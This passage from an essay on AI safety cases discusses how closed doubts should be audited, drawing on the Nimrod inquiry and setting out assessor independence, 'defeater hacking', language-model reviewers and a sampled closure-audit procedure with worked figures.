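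The UK military has since given such people a clearer role. *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK government's manual for air system safety cases, calls them "evidence owners" if their routine work supports part of the argument. Their orders or terms of reference can empower them to report weaknesses they notice. In an AI company, the analyst who watches the monitoring alerts at night would be an evidence owner for the one-day detection claim, and she may be the first to notice that a detection rule has stopped working.

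Internal challengers are there every day, but they are easy to ignore or abolish. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) described a ministry with a vast number of safety committees and a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions. He warned that everyone at a safety meeting can easily agree and feel good about it, and he wanted somebody at the back of the room to ask "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?" At the 2004 handover meetings, one person asking to see the list of open hazards might have been a sufficient check.

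The ministry had once employed people to ask such questions. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, lists what the ministry dismantled in those years, including full airworthiness audits and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety. It also removed a senior tier of airworthiness responsibility above the project team's leader, who told the inquiry that he had sometimes felt "abandoned". The leader's organisation had a target of cutting its output costs by 20% in about five years. A former senior officer said that officers had once needed to keep on top of airworthiness, but that by 2004 their promotion depended on controlling their budgets. An internal challenger there would have been asking colleagues whose careers depended on saving money to spend it on reopening hazards.

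A regulator is harder to abolish and can refuse approval. After the review, the UK government created the Military Aviation Authority, which began work in April 2010. According to slides by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. One of the four it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases", a change he hoped would stop people from assuming safety at the outset.

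But an official auditor can have every document and still not check whether the safety case is sound. One of Haddon-Cave's complaints about military safety cases was that audits looked at the process and neglected the substance. He found the same criticism in the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Such an auditor would confirm that H73 had an entry, a rating and a signature, but might not check whether the rating was justified.

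Signatures can also mean less than readers suppose. A UK government procedure for military safety case reports defines three kinds. "Agreeing" a report confirms that, as far as the signatory knows, it fairly represents the current situation. "Endorsing" it confirms that it meets the relevant policy and good practice. "Authorising" it confirms, among other things, that the project may issue it. A person could honestly give any of these signatures without having judged whether a particular rebuttal was good. A closure needs its own signature, with a plain meaning such as "I read the doubt, the answer and the evidence, and I think the answer is adequate."

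### Should the person who raised a doubt have a veto?

The person who raised doubt D1 (past novel attacks stayed hidden for weeks) knows what worried her, so if the developer answers with 500 detections of known attacks, she will notice faster than anyone else that this doesn't address novel ones. A rule that nobody can close a doubt without the consent of the person who raised it would have blocked most of the bad answers to D1.

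Organisations also tend to dismiss doubts because of who holds them. In 1998 a review team from the Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* records that a meeting on the team's report dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Ten years later, Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns from the lower ranks at Kinloss.

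"Lacking substantive evidence" would have been a fair objection if true, but "crew-room level" only describes where the objectors thought the doubt came from. If the review team had held a veto, the ministry couldn't have closed the matter with that remark.

But the 1998 warning also shows why a veto is too strong. The team was worried about a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. No test could settle this, so a veto might have kept the warning open for years whatever the ministry did. Some people who raise doubts are mistaken and won't change their minds. Others leave the company, have a grievance, or find the answer too technical to judge. If a single doubt can hold up a release for as long as its author likes, managers will try to control who may raise one.

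A veto can also hurt the person who has it. If D1 is the last open doubt before a launch, everyone in the company will know whose consent is missing. She might sign just to end the pressure, and her signature would then make a bad closure look unusually trustworthy.

It would be better to give her the right to an independent decision. The developer shows her the rebuttal before closing D1, and she has, say, ten working days to object in writing. If she objects, the decision goes to someone who manages neither her nor the author, and D1 stays open until that person decides. The record includes her objection and any reasons for overruling it. If she doesn't respond, the developer can close D1 but can't claim she agreed.

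The same right should apply when the developer accepts a doubt as a residual risk. She has no special authority over how much risk is tolerable, but she can say whether the entry describes the risk correctly.

### Who pays the assessor

QinetiQ was independent of BAE, which wrote most of the safety case, but QinetiQ's customer was the project team. The team wanted the work finished, and it then rated the outstanding hazards "Tolerable" itself. To object to that rating, QinetiQ would have had to tell its own client it was wrong.

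Being paid by the client doesn't fully explain QinetiQ's failure, since a client can't easily stop an adviser from reading the reports. QinetiQ also sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions there. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", according to Parallel Project Training's reprint of the summary. A publicly funded assessor who behaved this way would also have missed H73.

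Who pays the assessor affects the harder cases, where she has read everything and thinks a rebuttal is probably not good enough. If she hopes for another contract next year, she has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt, and she may not notice herself doing it.

A regulator could weaken this incentive by choosing the assessor and sending the developer the bill. Alternatively, the developer could pay the whole fee in advance for a term of several years, so that the assessor would lose no income over an unwelcome finding until the term ends. It could also be required to publish its reasons if it dismissed her early. None of these arrangements removes the problem completely, because assessors also need good relations with the industry to find work later. Companies and regulators can at least disclose who chose the assessor, who paid her, and what other work she does for the developer.

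A company that hires an assessor still needs people who can understand the findings. Haddon-Cave says an organisation that outsources work should remain an "intelligent customer" and not outsource its thinking. The Nimrod project team had a relatively junior person manage the safety case without enough supervision. A better adviser might have told this person that 40% of the hazards were open, but the team would still have needed someone who knew how to respond.

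### Defeater hacking

Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team deliberately omits, misclassifies or selectively includes doubts to make its safety case look robust. For example, a team might record plenty of minor doubts and leave out the systemic ones. The name follows "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

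Each form of hacking requires a different check:

| What the team does | Example with the monitoring argument | What could reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omits a serious doubt | Never records D1 | Incident reports, old test failures and interviews with staff |
| Misclassifies a doubt | Records D1 as "minor" | A second person rates the harm without seeing the first rating |
| Adds easy doubts | Records and closes 30 doubts about spelling mistakes in alerts | Results reported separately for serious doubts |

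A closure audit checks whether each rebuttal justifies the doubt's status. Because it examines only closed doubts, it can't detect omitted ones. Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, automated searches of logs and failure histories, and third-party assessment, but they haven't tested how well any of these would prevent hacking.

Their Defeater Card would help an assessor by giving space to disagreements between reviewers, which they consider important information. They argue that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones. The card records when somebody identified the defeater, but it has no separate field for who closed it or when. It also records contributors' expertise but not whether they work for the developer. The criteria behind the card do call for an audit trail and a history of decisions, so a careful team could add these details in the notes.

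The military's approach to hazard logs is closer to what an auditor needs. According to the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, a log should show what decisions people made, when and why. For each hazard, it should either recommend further action or formally document why the risk is acceptable. Even "further work required" counts as recommending further action, so the quality of the entries still matters. The log for H73 would have needed to specify what work was required, who would do it, and what would happen to the aircraft until then.

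An outsider can sometimes find problems using only the record. For example, a reviewer who knows nothing about drones could question the card for the drone with disagreeing sensors. It records that the drone's evasive manoeuvres were delayed by more than 1.5 seconds in two of eight test flights, and that this violated a limit of two seconds. But a delay of 1.6 seconds wouldn't violate that limit. Perhaps the 1.5 seconds came on top of some other delay, or perhaps one of the numbers is wrong.

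### Language models as reviewers

A safety case may contain hundreds of closed doubts, and a language model could read them all in an afternoon. Researchers have begun to study this use. Gohar and colleagues cite *Examining proposed uses of LLMs to produce or assess assurance arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, for NASA, 2025) and *LLMs as judges* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), which covers automatic review of safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation. Gohar and colleagues think cards could give such models the context they need, but caution that a model's training biases can undermine the credibility of its analysis. They also want teams to disclose which tools they used.

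A model is well suited to catching faults that are visible in the text. It could flag the drone's 1.5 seconds, an answer that a developer had pasted under 20 defeaters, or the answer to D1 that covers known attacks when the doubt is about novel ones. These faults are tedious to look for, so human reviewers often miss them.

A model may miss other faults because they aren't in the text. If a developer writes that attackers can't alter its logs, a model can check whether the sentence would answer D1, but it can't try to alter the logs. It would also have trouble detecting BAE's behaviour at the 2004 handover, because the misleading impression arose in a meeting. And if the developer used the same model to write the rebuttal, the model may be biased towards accepting it because the reasoning is in its own style. Barrett and colleagues' panel of 50 model instances had a similar weakness.

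A developer can test a model before relying on it. Suppose experienced assessors find that 20 of 100 closures are weak, and the model flags 16 of those 20 and eight of the other 80. Whether that is good enough depends on what the developer will use the model for.

| | Weak closures | Good closures | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the model | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |

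This model would be very useful for a first check. People would have 24 closures to reread instead of 100, and two-thirds of those 24 would have real faults. But relying on it alone would be dangerous, because it would pass four weak closures, one of which could be H73.

The developer should therefore let the model reopen a doubt but never close one. Checking a doubt that the model reopened by mistake takes somebody an hour or two, whereas one it closed by mistake may stay closed until an accident. Whenever the developer changes the model or its instructions, it should also repeat the test with examples the model hasn't seen. An author who knows which model will review her rebuttals can keep rewording a bad one until the model accepts it, so people still need to read some of the closures that the model didn't flag.

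### A closure audit

Nobody can re-examine every closure in a large safety case with equal care, so an auditor has to choose which ones to examine most closely. The procedure below is a proposal, and its figures are invented.

The auditor starts with a list of every closed doubt, including its earlier statuses and who changed them. She sorts it by how much harm could follow if each doubt were true, using her own judgement or a colleague's. She can't rely on the developer's ratings, because a bad closure often includes a bad rating. H73 was "Unclassified" and then "Tolerable", so an audit that sampled only hazards with a high official rating would have skipped it at either stage. She should treat anything unclassified as severe until somebody shows otherwise.

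Next she looks for signs that a closure took little effort. The rebuttal may be a bare assumption or cite no new evidence. The person who closed the doubt may also have written the rebuttal, or may have closed a dozen others on the same day, shortly before a release. She uses these signs to choose which closures to examine more closely. They don't prove that anything is wrong, since some doubts are easy to answer.

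Suppose the safety case has 150 closed doubts. The person checking them examines all the serious ones, half of the less serious ones that were closed without new evidence, and a tenth of the rest.

| Group | Closed doubts | Examined | Inadequate | Estimate for the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm possible | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Less serious, no new evidence | 40 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
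| Less serious, new evidence | 90 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 49 | 10 | 24 |

Ten of the 49 closures she examined (20%) were inadequate, but this overstates the problem because she deliberately chose suspicious ones. Scaling each group up to its full size gives an estimate of 24 out of 150, or 16%. That estimate is rough because the single failure in the last group counts as ten. If she had picked a good closure instead, the estimate would have been 14. The result for serious doubts needed no scaling because she examined all 20.

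The reviewer shouldn't know the recorded status while she judges a closure. If she sees "refuted", she may assume that a competent colleague has already settled the matter. An assistant can remove the status from each entry and mix in some doubts that are still open, so that she can't assume every entry was closed. She then reads the doubt, the answer and the evidence, and decides what the status should be. She applies the same tests as for any rebuttal, starting with whether it answers the recorded doubt. Removing the status won't always hide it, since an author may have written "we therefore consider this closed" in the text.

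A second reader should judge the same entries separately. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers seldom flagged the same passages, so one reader will probably miss a lot. Two readers also make it possible to estimate what both of them missed. Suppose the first finds eight inadequate closures and the second finds six, with four in common. The second reader found half of the first reader's eight. If she finds about half of all the bad closures, her six suggest a total of 12:

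estimated total = 8 × 6 / 4 = 12

The two readers found ten bad closures between them, so about two are probably still hidden. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that every bad closure is equally easy to spot, but both readers will tend to miss the subtle ones, so the true number is likely to be higher.

At three hours per closure, 49 closures would take each reader about 147 hours, or roughly four working weeks. That is a lot for a small company but little compared with the cost of building a frontier AI model. The developer could save time by auditing the 20 serious closures first.

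When a reader finds a closure inadequate, the doubt should become active again until the developer gives a better answer. If the developer disagrees with the reader, sometimes rightly, both sides should publish their reasons. For D1, a full account might tell attackers how to avoid detection, so the developer could publish a summary and show the details to a regulator. The summary should still identify the doubt and explain the disagreement, which a line like "The auditor made some minor observations" would not do.

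The share of closures that an audit reopens is useful but easy to misread. A low share may mean that the rebuttals were good or that the auditor was lax. A developer can also lower it by recording easy doubts. If the developer in the table added 50 trivial doubts and closed them all properly, the estimate would fall from 24 out of 150 (16%) to 24 out of 200 (12%), although no bad closure had been fixed. The result for serious doubts, 4 out of 20, wouldn't change, so this is the figure to put first.

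People have tried parts of this procedure separately. Greenwell and colleagues used two separate readers, but on ordinary arguments and without hiding anything from them. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards in two case studies. The UK military's manual already divides a safety case into areas that can serve as the basis for internal or external audit. The weighted sample, the hidden statuses and the reopened share would need their own trial, preferably on an old safety case whose system later failed in a known way. Auditors who didn't know the history could then test whether the procedure finds the badly closed doubt.

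### Auditing an AI developer

In reviewing Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR in effect audited how one doubt was closed. METR had the staff survey's questions, so it could see that the lowest answer option combined very different levels of doubt. Someone who read only that none of the 16 employees believed the model could replace a researcher couldn't have seen this.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, even though it thought the survey was poor evidence. An auditor needs a way to record both judgments. If she can choose only between "closed properly" and "closed wrongly", she has to either approve a bad rebuttal or imply that the system is dangerous. With a third option, "probably right, but the answer doesn't show it", she could tell the developer to replace the rebuttal without alarming others.

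METR could ask Anthropic to correct the risk report but had no authority to change the doubt's status. Its findings also came too late to affect the original decision to release the model.

Laws and voluntary commitments can give outside auditors access to AI companies, but the kind of access may vary. An evaluator who works on site with unlimited use of the newest model might never see the list of doubts that the developer has closed. H73 and the survey give some idea of how useful each kind of access is.

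| What the auditor can see | Would she have caught H73? | Would she have caught the survey's flaw? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finished summary | No, because H73 is "Tolerable" | No, because "none of the 16" sounds decisive |
| The review process | Perhaps, if she asked who was auditing the closures | No, because two internal teams had been involved |
| The list of closed doubts, with their history | Probably, because "Open" became "Tolerable" | Perhaps, if she wondered why a survey had replaced the tests |
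| The evidence behind each closure | Very likely, if she read it | Yes, from the answer options |

Many audits stop at the first two rows, because a developer can provide those documents without exposing any of its arguments. Developers have some good reasons to be careful with the rest, since the record of closed doubts may describe security weaknesses, and a leak could help attackers or competitors. A developer can reduce this risk by having the auditor read the record on its premises and agreeing in advance which details she may publish. If the developer also chooses which closures she reads, it will pick ones where the doubt was properly answered.

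Timing matters as much as access. An auditor who arrives two days before a release can't examine 20 serious closures, and everyone will hope she finds nothing. She should start while the developer is still closing doubts, and the developer should agree beforehand that a serious doubt she reopens will delay the release or restrict who can use the system. At the Nimrod handover, the project team and QinetiQ could both have refused to sign, but neither had read enough to know they should.
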